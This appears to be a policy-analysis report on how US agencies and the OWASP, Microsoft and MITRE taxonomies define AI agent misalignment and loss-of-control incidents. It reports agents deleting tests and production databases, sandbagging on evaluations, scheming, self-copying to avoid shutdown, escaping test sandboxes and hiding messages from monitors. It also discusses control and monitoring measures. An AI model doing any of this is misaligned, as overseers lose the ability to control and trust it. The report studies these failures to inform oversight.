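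### Princeton's unreliable agents

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers predicted that most commenters would write about attacks and backdoors, and wrote about uncompromised models instead. But they noted that "agents need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because agents may simply be unreliable.

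The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They used twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faults and with harmless changes, such as a reworded request.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
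- Safety is whether it respects set constraints, and how much harm results when it does not.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. On open-ended tasks, agents had not improved at predicting which ones they would get right, so they often can't tell when they are about to fail and should ask for help. By one estimate, agents working unsupervised on critical infrastructure would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, which no current agent approached.

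This is the most measurable account of uncompromised agents among these filings, and a standards body could adopt much of it quickly. But it handles misalignment badly, because an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal could score better than one that pursues the right goal erratically. If testers give the software company's agent the same failing build five times and it deletes the tests every time, it is consistent. If it does the same when they reword the instruction, it is also robust, and if it is confident that the build will pass, it is right. Only the safety measures could catch the problem, and only if someone had listed deleting tests as a violation.

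The Princeton University filing also weakens Anthropic's claim, made about NIST's security documents, that existing frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. The Princeton researchers cite ISO/PAS 21448, a car-industry document on systems that behave unsafely although every component works as designed, and mention the rules for aviation software and nuclear risk assessment. Safety engineers in these industries treat internal failures as seriously as external ones. An advocate who finds NIST's security vocabulary too narrow could therefore ask NIST to borrow from safety engineering instead of stretching the definition of an incident.

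### Loss of control under other names

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank. Most of their proposals concern attacks and access, and they bring in misalignment mainly through monitoring. Developers and users can often read the reasoning that an agent produces as it works, and the paper calls this reasoning a critical place to look for both misalignment and compromise. It makes a similar point about human checkpoints. Treating the two problems together works well for a checkpoint, since a manager who refuses a suspicious payment need not know whether an attacker or the agent's own aims caused it. But an investigator who reads the reasoning afterwards has to identify the cause, because changing a stolen password will not correct a bad goal.

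Hayum and colleagues came closer to loss of control when they discussed "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to keep running without any person in charge of it. Such an agent would have to place itself on outside computers, earn money online to pay for them, improve itself, evade attempts to shut it down and copy itself to other machines. The researchers thought the minimum abilities for this were "not far off" and said some people were already building platforms to support it. They asked CAISI to work out how capable an agent would have to be to do this, and to study how agents behave on those platforms.

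Few other passages on agent security describe loss of control so concretely. The proposed defence, however, is for operators of internet-connected software to protect themselves from such agents. This approach treats an uncontrolled agent as another outside attacker, which security teams know how to handle. It gives less attention to the organisation that lost control of the agent and what that organisation could have done earlier.

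They also describe harm that involves no attacker and no misbehaving agent. In one experiment they cite, only two of 15 language models managed a shared resource, such as a fishing lake, without exhausting it. Agents can also exchange hidden messages in ordinary-looking text while another AI system watches them. The shared-resource experiment matters for how standards define misalignment, because every agent might follow its own instructions while the group does something that none of the users intended. A test that examines one agent at a time would miss this.

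Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made the most direct request for alignment research. According to its *All Governances Papers*, Apollo recommended that NIST speed up "the science of scheming" and of misalignment evaluations more broadly. Scheming is when a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo also asked for ways to deal with models that recognise when someone is testing them, and it named loss of control as a possible result of the new threats from agents. The January notice had left out or only implied these concerns, but Apollo could raise them because they bore on the security of agents.

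The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, seems to have sought a more conventional tool. Wallsten and Oh Lam list it with the defence company Lockheed Martin as asking for an extension of MITRE's ATLAS and a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known software flaws. An entry in the database would give misaligned behaviour a name that vendors and customers recognise. But a CVE entry normally describes a flaw that a vendor can reproduce and patch. Hayum and colleagues observe that agents' flaws are harder to reproduce, hard to repair precisely and hard to confirm as fixed even after retraining. A catalogue of misalignment would probably have to record patterns of behaviour in particular models and the conditions under which they occurred.

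### How NIST summarised the answers

In May 2026 NIST published its own account of the comments as AI 800-5. In the abstract, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents present new security threats and that existing cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. They don't mention specification gaming, misaligned objectives or uncompromised models.

The abstract's omission of misalignment is weak evidence that NIST had lost interest in it. The abstract is a single paragraph and doesn't name any other specific threat either, including prompt injection. The summary also had to reflect the comments, many of which were about attackers, identity and permissions. If it gave misalignment a small share of its space, that could be because companies had filled the docket with other subjects. Testing for dilution would require comparing the share of filings that discussed uncompromised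 agents with the share of the summary those filings received.

The revision of AI 600-1 in 2024 is therefore the clearest example of dilution in this period, though it involved only one phrase in one document. It shows that NIST can drop misalignment from a document after the draft stage, but not how often this happens or whether a well-placed comment would have kept the phrase in. The January request for information, which covered misaligned objectives, is evidence that the subject can return, but it doesn't commit the agency to anything. By May 2026, NIST had not yet told companies what to do about misaligned objectives in agents.

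According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST during the consultation that the legal definition of a security incident does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Unlike the 2024 phrase, this gave officials a precise problem to solve and commercial support for solving it. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would define an "uninstructed" action without requiring an attacker.

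## The October 2026 US guidance on agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". That phrase describes misalignment well. The agencies then defined such incidents more precisely, and how useful the guidance is to alignment researchers depends largely on that definition.

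### Audience and stages

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but said the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Developers reduce safeguards to test a model's full capabilities.

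Cihon had worried that standards have little influence on leading developers. The government wrote this guidance for those developers first and for ordinary users of agents second. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one damaging incident involving an agent, though the figure does not separate attacks from agents' own errors. Many of the companies that reported incidents probably never train a model.

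The practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design and Implement Technical Controls; Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness |
| Detect | Monitor for Unexpected Activity; Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity |
| Respond | Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence; Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity |
| Recover | Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity |
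| Report | Coordinate with Affected Parties; Notify Government; Share Information Publicly |

### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take a significant action that the agencies call "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The action must also compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not harm anyone outside the organisation. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

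The limit may be explicit or implicit, so an action can breach it even if nobody foresaw and forbade that action. The software company had no rule against deleting tests, but anyone who asks for a passing build implicitly expects the tests to remain. The company could therefore treat the deletion as a control incident if it considers the action significant. Several weeks of wrong refunds would be a good reason for that judgment.

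The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They listed severity scores among the areas for future work, and in the meantime they want each organisation to choose its own criteria. This clearly leaves room for checklist compliance, because a developer that wants to record few control incidents can choose criteria that few incidents meet.

The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so an investigator can record a control incident without deciding whether the agent had aims of its own. Security professionals and alignment researchers might never agree on that question. The drawback is that the definition can't separate a harmless event from a dangerous one when they differ only in motive.

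### Five cases under two definitions

An event can meet the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident in two ways. It can jeopardise one of the three security properties "without lawful authority" (the harm test), or it can break or threaten to break the law or a security or acceptable-use policy (the policy test). The table applies both tests and the October definition to Anthropic's three cases and two others. No agency has ruled on any of these cases, so the entries are interpretations of the two definitions.

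| Case | Harm test | Policy test | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails | Arguable | Usually no | Arguable, and perhaps too minor |
| Agent without email access sends a message through a calendar invitation | No | Only if a rule forbids it | Yes, if significant |
| Agent infers salaries from files it may read | Disputed | Yes, if a rule makes salaries confidential | Yes, if significant |
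| Injected text hijacks an agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent deliberately underperforms on a test | No | Usually no | Arguable, and hard to detect |

Deleting the emails plainly harmed their availability to the user. But the agent had permission to delete messages, and the wording of the request arguably covered these ones, so it is doubtful that the agent acted "without lawful authority". The October definition is similarly hard to apply, because an agent that follows one reasonable reading of an instruction has arguably received that instruction. The agencies' advice on prevention is more useful here, because it asks operators to write instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits.

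A real and far more serious deletion happened in May 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. According to IT Brew, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. That permission weakens any claim under the harm test. The October definition applies more easily, because a company doesn't need a written rule to expect that a routine task won't delete its database.

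In the calendar case, the agent damaged no data, and the policy test depends on whether the company had a rule against agents messaging people. If the company had only withheld an email account, the agent may not have broken any rule. The October definition covers the case either way, because withholding email is itself a control. The agencies also list unauthorised communications with external parties among their examples of control incidents.

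The salary case is similar, since the company can cite its block on the personnel system. It is harder to classify if an employee asked the agent what a colleague earns. The agencies name two possible sources of direction, the operator and an adversary, and an employee asking out of curiosity may be neither. On a literal reading, the agent's action is then uninstructed even though a person asked for it.

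These two cases suggest that the old definition was more flexible than Anthropic and Microsoft implied when they told NIST that it does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A company can bring many authorised actions under the policy test by writing an acceptable-use policy for its agents. However, the company has to foresee those actions, and the word "implicit" removes much of that need.

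In the fourth case, an agent reads a supplier's web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agencies deliberately exclude this case. A footnote counts actions caused by injected text, or by a backdoor planted in the model, as instructed. The old definition fully covers this attack, so the exclusion leaves no gap as long as investigators can tell which kind of event occurred.

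Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can break into computers, and the agent does badly on purpose. It alters no information and breaks no ordinary policy. But the test exists to inform human oversight, so a false result arguably compromises a measure of the kind the agencies describe, though lawyers might dispute whether holding back is an "action". Detection is a bigger problem, because only its purpose distinguishes this agent from one that is bad at the task. If evaluators find no sign of that purpose in the agent's reasoning, they will record a low score, and the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

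The new definition also keeps the word "occurrence" from the old one, so neither covers a gradual loss of control, such as when a company's engineers stop reading their agent's changes over time.

### Telling an attack from an agent's own error

The footnote on injected text makes an incident's category depend on what caused the agent's action, which responders often won't know when an alarm goes off. An agent that sends out a customer list looks the same from outside whether it followed planted text or its own mistaken plan. Anthropic had made a similar point about false beliefs in an agent's memory. The October scheme puts harm from a planted belief and harm from a mistaken one in different categories.

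*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an organisation should record when someone compromises its agent. It draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, including people from Microsoft, IBM and the OWASP project on generative AI. Security reporting, they explain, normally assumes an attacker and a victim, with the system's operator as the victim. They left incidents caused by the AI system itself outside their main subject, naming that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, but thought their way of describing an agent could be useful there too.

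The records they recommend would also help to apply the October definition. They want organisations to document what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, and which agent delegated work to which, so that an investigator can trace the origin of a breach. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may run out before anyone recognises an attack prepared in small steps. An organisation that keeps its logs only for the legal minimum might never learn whether it had a control incident or a cybersecurity incident.

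Organisations must report cybersecurity incidents where existing law requires it, but the agencies ask them to share information on control incidents and near-misses voluntarily. A company that is unsure what caused an event and would rather keep quiet therefore has a reason to classify it as a control incident, provided nobody's systems were broken into.

### Misalignment without the word

The agencies don't use the word "misalignment" or mention catastrophic harm in their introduction, definitions or opening practices. A detailed summary of all ten practices in the National Law Review contains neither term. But TechTarget's *News brief* reports that in the spring two of the three agencies, CISA and NSA, with partners from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, had listed "behavioral misalignment" among their concerns about agents, alongside privilege creep and obscured records.

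The agencies attribute the new difficulties mainly to agents' autonomy and advanced cyber capabilities, and elsewhere to their "nondeterministic nature". This explains how an agent could get past a control but not why it would try. The agencies tell readers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, but don't mention that training could have taught an agent to look for them.

The practices overlap with alignment research much more than this vocabulary suggests. According to the National Law Review, developers should monitor agents' reasoning as well as their outputs, keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and assume that a monitored model's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. They should also have people verify key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. These precautions make sense only if the agent may work against its overseers.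 Alignment researchers developed this approach, which they call "AI control", for models that might be misaligned.

One recommendation, which the agencies call "training-safe recovery", is that after an incident during training, the developer should restart in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. The second condition reflects a known worry that if a developer penalises a model every time a monitor spots a bad plan in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its plans. The agencies offer no theory of what causes unsanctioned actions, but they ask that voluntary reports concentrate on those actions and the explanation for them.

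The guidance does understate the scale of the danger, as Soares would expect. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, was published in July 2025. It defined loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The October definition keeps the failure of oversight but leaves out the consequences. Its examples include unauthorised payments and the misuse of physical machinery. An official who reads it will learn that agents can escape supervision, but not that some researchers fear they might do so irreversibly.

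### Advocacy, groundwork or incidents

According to ExecutiveGov's summary, NIST said the guidance drew on the AI Action Plan, the May workshop, existing incident-response frameworks, CAISI's experience of running secure tests of advanced models, and feedback from members of the consortium's Task Group 8. That account does not include the January consultation, the summer's incidents or advocates.

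The best evidence that the consultation influenced the guidance is another footnote, in which the agencies quoted the legal definition in full and explained how a control incident differs from it. In doing so, they answered Anthropic's and Microsoft's complaint almost point by point. The footnote is weaker evidence that advocacy had an influence, because both commenters are large companies that sell AI products. The definition and the explanation around it omit the terms that alignment groups had offered NIST, such as "scheming" and "synthetic insider threat".

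The workshop took place on 14 May and drew more than 400 participants. NIST's programme listed Peter Cihon and a colleague as opening the discussion with a session called "Sketching the Problem Space". One of the two main sessions covered attacks on AI systems. The other, "Misuse and Malfunction", had speakers from the AI Incident Database, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also chairs the group drafting a US standard on frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research and the Center for a New American Security had all raised misalignment or loss of control in the consultation, but none had a speaker on the programme.

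Incidents without an attacker still came up. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, listed "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional AI incidents in slides apparently prepared for one of the workshop's short talks. A researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute also contributed a recorded talk. In its own guidance on responding to AI incidents, the institute argues that frameworks such as NIST's do not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior".

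The workshop may also have supplied controls. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued there that defenders of agents now have to look for warning signs in a model's reasoning and contain an agent by its permissions instead of its place on the network. The October practices include both monitoring reasoning and withdrawing credentials. But Lambros was speaking about agents under attack. An advocate could reasonably say that security experts had arrived at much of the useful material without help from alignment researchers.

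NIST's January questions were largely about agents in use, but the October practices are about training and evaluation, when the agent is still inside the developer's own systems. The incidents at AI companies, unlike the workshop and consultation, explain this shift. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet that The Vanguard USA quotes, called the October guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. It also noted that several companies had said over the summer that their models had escaped such environments.

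Some details of the guidance match the largest case, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is close to specification gaming. In October the agencies advised developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels.

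Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The US agencies' examples of a control incident include an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error".

These matches suggest that incidents shaped the advice, but a careful drafter might have written the same advice without them. Commenters had warned NIST about covert communication among agents months earlier. The task group's history also suggests that incidents played a role, since the group was not among those NIST announced in May and its subject became urgent over the summer.

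Most probably, the Action Plan and the workshop would have led to some guidance on AI incidents anyway, and it began with agents escaping from developers because of the summer's events. The consultation may have contributed the comparison with the legal definition. NIST's internal drafts from before July could confirm or refute this. If it is right, advocates gained most from having already made an argument that officials could use when the incidents came, whose timing advocates could not control.

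The task group also shows who was closest to the drafting. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group's intended members as organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. The guidance describes its audience in almost the same words. Developers knew more than anyone about the incidents, so their advice was valuable, but they also had an interest in a definition that let them decide what counted as "significant". An alignment organisation could plausibly belong to such a group if it runs evaluations, but would find its place harder to justify if it only writes policy papers.

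### What critics found missing

Ariel Parnes, who co-founded a security company, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance is for the organisations running the agents and leaves the agents' victims exposed. Parnes also criticises it for excluding injected instructions and giving too little attention to agents' identities.

His complaint about victims is partly right. The agencies do ask developers to notify affected parties, including third parties whose systems an agent merely passed through, and to give their responders timelines and transcripts. They also want developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. But these measures depend on the developer's cooperation. The agencies give no advice to a company that finds an unknown agent in its network on how to recognise it, whom to call or how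 to stop it. This is a serious gap for loss of control, because in the worst cases the developer can no longer control the agent either.

Excluding injection is easier to defend. Companies already have frameworks for attacks, and a category that combined attacks with uninstructed actions would have let a developer blame an unnamed attacker for its own model's conduct. Parnes's point still applies to victims, who suffer the same damage either way and cannot inspect the agent that caused it.

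The Russian technology site iXBT, in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), criticises the practices as a checklist that combines existing methods and contains no fundamentally new protection. That criticism is fair for the preparatory controls, such as limiting access and networks, which any security department would recognise. But the advice on recovery during training has little precedent in ordinary incident response, and the definition is new to federal guidance.

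A National Law Review article, by contrast, overstates the document's novelty by calling it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. CISA and NSA had issued their joint guidance with allies in the spring. The article's lead author, the lawyer Frances Green, belongs to a task force of NIST's consortium. Her prediction that the two new definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation seems more plausible, since lawyers often borrow official wording for contract terms.

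### The definition in later drafts

NIST kept to the older view of threats in its next publications on agents. On 27 October it posted *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three colleagues. Booth had chaired a session at the May workshop, so he presumably knew about the work on incidents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets respond to impersonation, privilege creep, stolen credentials and prompt injection. More than 600 responses to a February concept paper helped shape them.

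One tenet would nevertheless help against misalignment. It separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, so the permission check doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Like the controls Mallah proposed, it would have helped the software company with the administrator's password but not with the deleted tests.

The next document was a taxonomy of attacks against machine learning and ways to mitigate them, SP 2400-102, which NIST (2026) released as a first public draft on 9 November. It includes a new index of attacks on agents. The drafters arranged the taxonomy by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, so it has no natural place for an uninstructed action, which has no attacker. According to NIST's announcement, the terms are meant to inform other standards and establish a common language for the security of AI systems, so the omission matters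 beyond this document.

NIST set 18 December as the deadline for comments on the draft. A request to add misaligned objectives to a taxonomy of attacks would probably fail, and reasonably so. An advocate could instead ask for a sentence in the introduction stating that uninstructed actions are outside the taxonomy's scope and referring readers to the October definition. Security teams that use the taxonomy as their list of threats would then at least know it is incomplete.

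Congress may also keep using the old category. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report "security incidents" within 72 hours. The bill's definition of that phrase would determine whether a supplier had to report an agent that got round its overseers without breaking into anything. Legislators could instead use the category in the October guidance.

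Pustozerova and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification for making AI systems controllable by something outside them, which deliberately does not assume that the controller is a person. A company that used one AI system to control another could meet that specification and still have a control incident under the US definition, which refers to human oversight. Anyone who proposes the October wording to ISO will have to resolve this difference.

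The most promising place for the definition is NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, because it is written for all kinds of organisations, not just frontier developers. Participants in the May workshop wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to NIST's report, which ExecutiveGov summarises in *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update the guide for AI and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B could bring the deleted tests to the attention of an ordinary company's security team. NIST has not committed to either part or set a deadline for the update.

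## Misalignment in the taxonomies that vendors and volunteers write

Advocates who don't want to wait for NIST to update its general incident guide can try to get misalignment into the threat taxonomies that companies and volunteers publish. OWASP included an entry on misaligned agents in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, a month before NIST opened its consultation. For the three best-known taxonomies, though, it is only partly true that this route is the quickest and most open.

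### Who can get an entry in

OWASP comes closest to an open process. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and suppliers with input to the list, and invited other researchers and policymakers to contribute to later versions. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who all held leading posts in the project, describe a public draft, thousands of comments and a board of expert reviewers. They designed the entries to respond to past incidents and attach a real case to most entries.

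Choosing entries based on incidents favours dangers that leave a public record. An agent that wipes a database gets into the news, but one that deliberately underperforms on a test may never be noticed, so people who want that behaviour listed would have little evidence to show those writing the list.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name eleven of the reviewers, who came from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and similar organisations. None of the eleven represented an organisation that works mainly on alignment. Alignment researchers may have been among the other contributors, but they did not hold the most visible posts.

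People at security companies worked on the OWASP list. Zenity names Katz, a co-leader of the list, as one of its staff. It also advises security chiefs to ask vendors what they have contributed to such frameworks, so the time its staff spend on OWASP helps it sell its products. An alignment organisation would have to take that time from its research.

Outsiders have no formal way to contribute to Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems. The company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, published the first version in April 2025. According to the abstract of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the team worked with "stakeholders across the company", who may have included people who know alignment research. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and the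 effects of each. The method covers failures that happen without an attacker, and the team looked for safety failures as well as security failures. An outsider's only options are to publish research that the team might read or to get to know its members. Two of the team's leaders sat on OWASP's review board, so working on the OWASP list is one way to meet them.

MITRE's ATLAS grew out of a 2020 project by Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). MITRE accepts outside work. Zenity says its researchers contributed 14 techniques and subtechniques concerning agents and several case studies, in a collaboration it dates to October 2025. A small alignment group with good evidence could presumably do the same.

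ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, describes what attackers do, which is an obstacle to including misalignment. The software company's agent found an administrator's password and used it, as many intruders do, so MITRE could in principle record such a case with the agent as the attacker, and defenders would learn something from it. The deleted tests would still not fit in ATLAS, because deleting them involved no intruder's technique.

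The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with more than 45 sponsors, is another place to raise misalignment. Anyone may join its technical work for free, but only sponsors vote on the final texts, with one vote each. Anthropic and OpenAI have seats on its board, so alignment researchers at those companies could try to raise the issue through their colleagues.

### About a year for each edition

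According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository for an early draft of an OWASP agent list dates from 15 November 2024. OWASP released the finished list nearly 13 months later, on 10 December 2025, and its page for the list still offered that first edition at the end of November 2026. The project had been doing other work, and in September OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its separate list for language-model applications.

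Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* appeared in June 2026, more than 13 months after the original taxonomy, and presents lessons from a year of red teaming.

This is much faster than ISO, barely faster than NIST was with its incident guidance, and slower than the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter. But work on a taxonomy can start at any time, without a ministry's permission.

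### The entry on rogue agents

OWASP numbers the risks ASI01 to ASI10, after its Agentic Security Initiative. Misalignment falls under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". The entry defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Read strictly, that definition excludes an agent that nobody attacked and that means no harm.

The rest of the entry is much closer to alignment research. The summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, includes these patterns:

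- agents that appear compliant while they pursue hidden objectives, which OWASP calls "goal drift and scheming";
- agents that game the measures by which people judge them, or "reward hacking";
- agents that cooperate with one another or copy themselves, so that shutting one down achieves little;
- agents that take over trusted workflows, or that go on misbehaving after someone has removed the malicious source.

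In one scenario, an agent told to minimise costs finds that deleting the company's production backups works best. This is the same failure as the deleted tests, but it does more damage. In another, an agent uses the interfaces for setting up new machines to create unauthorised copies of itself. In a third, an agent learns from a poisoned source to send data out of the company and keeps doing so after the source is gone.

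Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarised the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" when they announced the list. Their example was the coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a user's live database in 2025. No attacker was involved in that case either. Misalignment is clearer in the announcement and the main example than in the definition.

OWASP's advice is mostly about noticing and containing a rogue agent. It recommends that organisations keep reliable logs, give each agent a verifiable identity and a signed statement of what it is supposed to do, watch for departures from that statement, and be able to shut the agent off at once. Most of these measures resemble the controls that Mallah later proposed to NIST.

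| Concern in alignment research | Treatment in ASI10 |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Kept, as reward hacking, with the deleted backups as a scenario |
| Hidden aims | Kept, under the researchers' own word "scheming" |
| Self-copying to avoid shutdown | Kept |
| Wrong aims without an attacker | Changed: present in the examples, missing from the definition |
| Wrong aims that a model learned in training | Changed into drift away from earlier good behaviour |
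| People unable to stop the system | Mostly lost, since the advice relies on a shutdown that works |
| Very large or irreversible harm | Lost: the consequences are leaks, misinformation, hijacked workflows and sabotage |

The entry kept more than the US guidance of October 2026, whose definitions leave out scheming.

The change in the meaning of "drift" affects what a monitor can detect. According to PointGuard AI, the entry concerns the loss of an agent's "behavioral integrity", which assumes that the agent behaved well to begin with. Alignment researchers use the word differently. A post from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, uses "drift" for the tendency of models to become misaligned as developers modify them more often. It compares this with training that rewards a model for exploiting flaws in its scoring. A model can come out of that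 training misaligned before any customer has used it. If the software company's agent deletes failing tests from its first day, a monitor that learns the agent's normal behaviour will treat deleting tests as normal.

ASI10 also groups misaligned agents with hijacked ones, because it is defined by how an agent behaves after going wrong. Unlike the October guidance, it lets a responder classify an incident before knowing the cause. But a company that uses ASI10 alone may replace a stolen credential and redeploy the same misaligned model.

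The security company Trend Micro had offered a way round this in 2024. Its research divided rogue AI into malicious systems, built to attack; subverted systems, taken over by an attacker; and accidental ones. *Rogue AI Part 4* points out that accidental cases often stem from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. If OWASP had used these three labels, misalignment would have had its own heading within ASI10.

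The same series shows how alignment research can reach security companies without alignment researchers sitting on any committee. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 3* quotes Apollo Research's finding that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, and notes that Apollo believed the model could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe. A year later, "scheming" was in OWASP's list. There is no evidence that the Trend Micro article led to its inclusion, but the word comes from alignment research, and none of the reviewers named by OWASP's leaders came from an alignment organisation. Publishing test results that security companies can quote may have done more here than taking part in OWASP's work would have.

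### What "rogue" means to different readers

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which an Australian asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The request was harmless, and Axios blames no outside attacker. A strict reading of "malicious or compromised" in the definition would exclude the case from ASI10, while a reading based on the scenarios would include it.

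The word "rogue" adds to the confusion. According to *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), the rogue agents in Microsoft's first taxonomy were agents that somebody injects into a system, so a security engineer who learned the term there will expect an intruder. Some AI researchers dislike the word for another reason. Agents built to find software exploits have broken into systems, and Mitchell, a critic quoted in Scientific American, thinks describing them as "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made those incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, saw a separate problem in the routes the agents repeatedly chose.

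Summaries of ASI10 differ accordingly. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* writes of "compromised or malicious agents" and autonomous insider threats, and omits misalignment. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* omits attackers and describes agents that optimise themselves into harmful behaviour. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* keeps both, as "compromised or misaligned agents". These pages come from two security vendors and a trade publication, so they are little evidence of what companies do, but they show that one of the largest security vendors has taken the entry to be about attackers.

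### Who cites the list, and for what

When Sotiropoulos and colleagues released the Top 10, they reported that other organisations had already adopted their earlier publications. Microsoft's taxonomy referred to their threat document, NVIDIA's safety framework drew on their guide to threat modelling, and GoDaddy had put their proposed naming service for agents into operation. None of this adoption concerned rogue agents in particular, and the naming service deals with identity.

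Zenity gives the same three examples to support its own standing. Microsoft's red-team leaders reviewed OWASP's list, and OWASP counts Microsoft's reference to its work as uptake. Zenity took part in both OWASP and ATLAS, and cites both. Citations within such a small circle are weaker evidence than the same number from unconnected sources.

Government filings are better evidence, because nobody has to mention OWASP when writing to NIST. Wallsten and Oh Lam list the agentic list and ATLAS among the frameworks that commenters cited in the 2026 consultation, but do not break the citations down by entry. Two of the commenters' leading subjects, indirect prompt injection and identity, match ASI01 ("Agent Goal Hijack") and ASI03. None of the ten themes was about agents that pursue the wrong aims. Commenters seem to have used the list mainly as a reference for attacks they already wanted to discuss.

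Microsoft's product documentation *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* pairs the list with features of Agent 365 and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. This shows that Microsoft takes the list seriously enough to use it in selling its products, but not that customers have changed how they supervise agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* claims to cover all ten risks but illustrates four.

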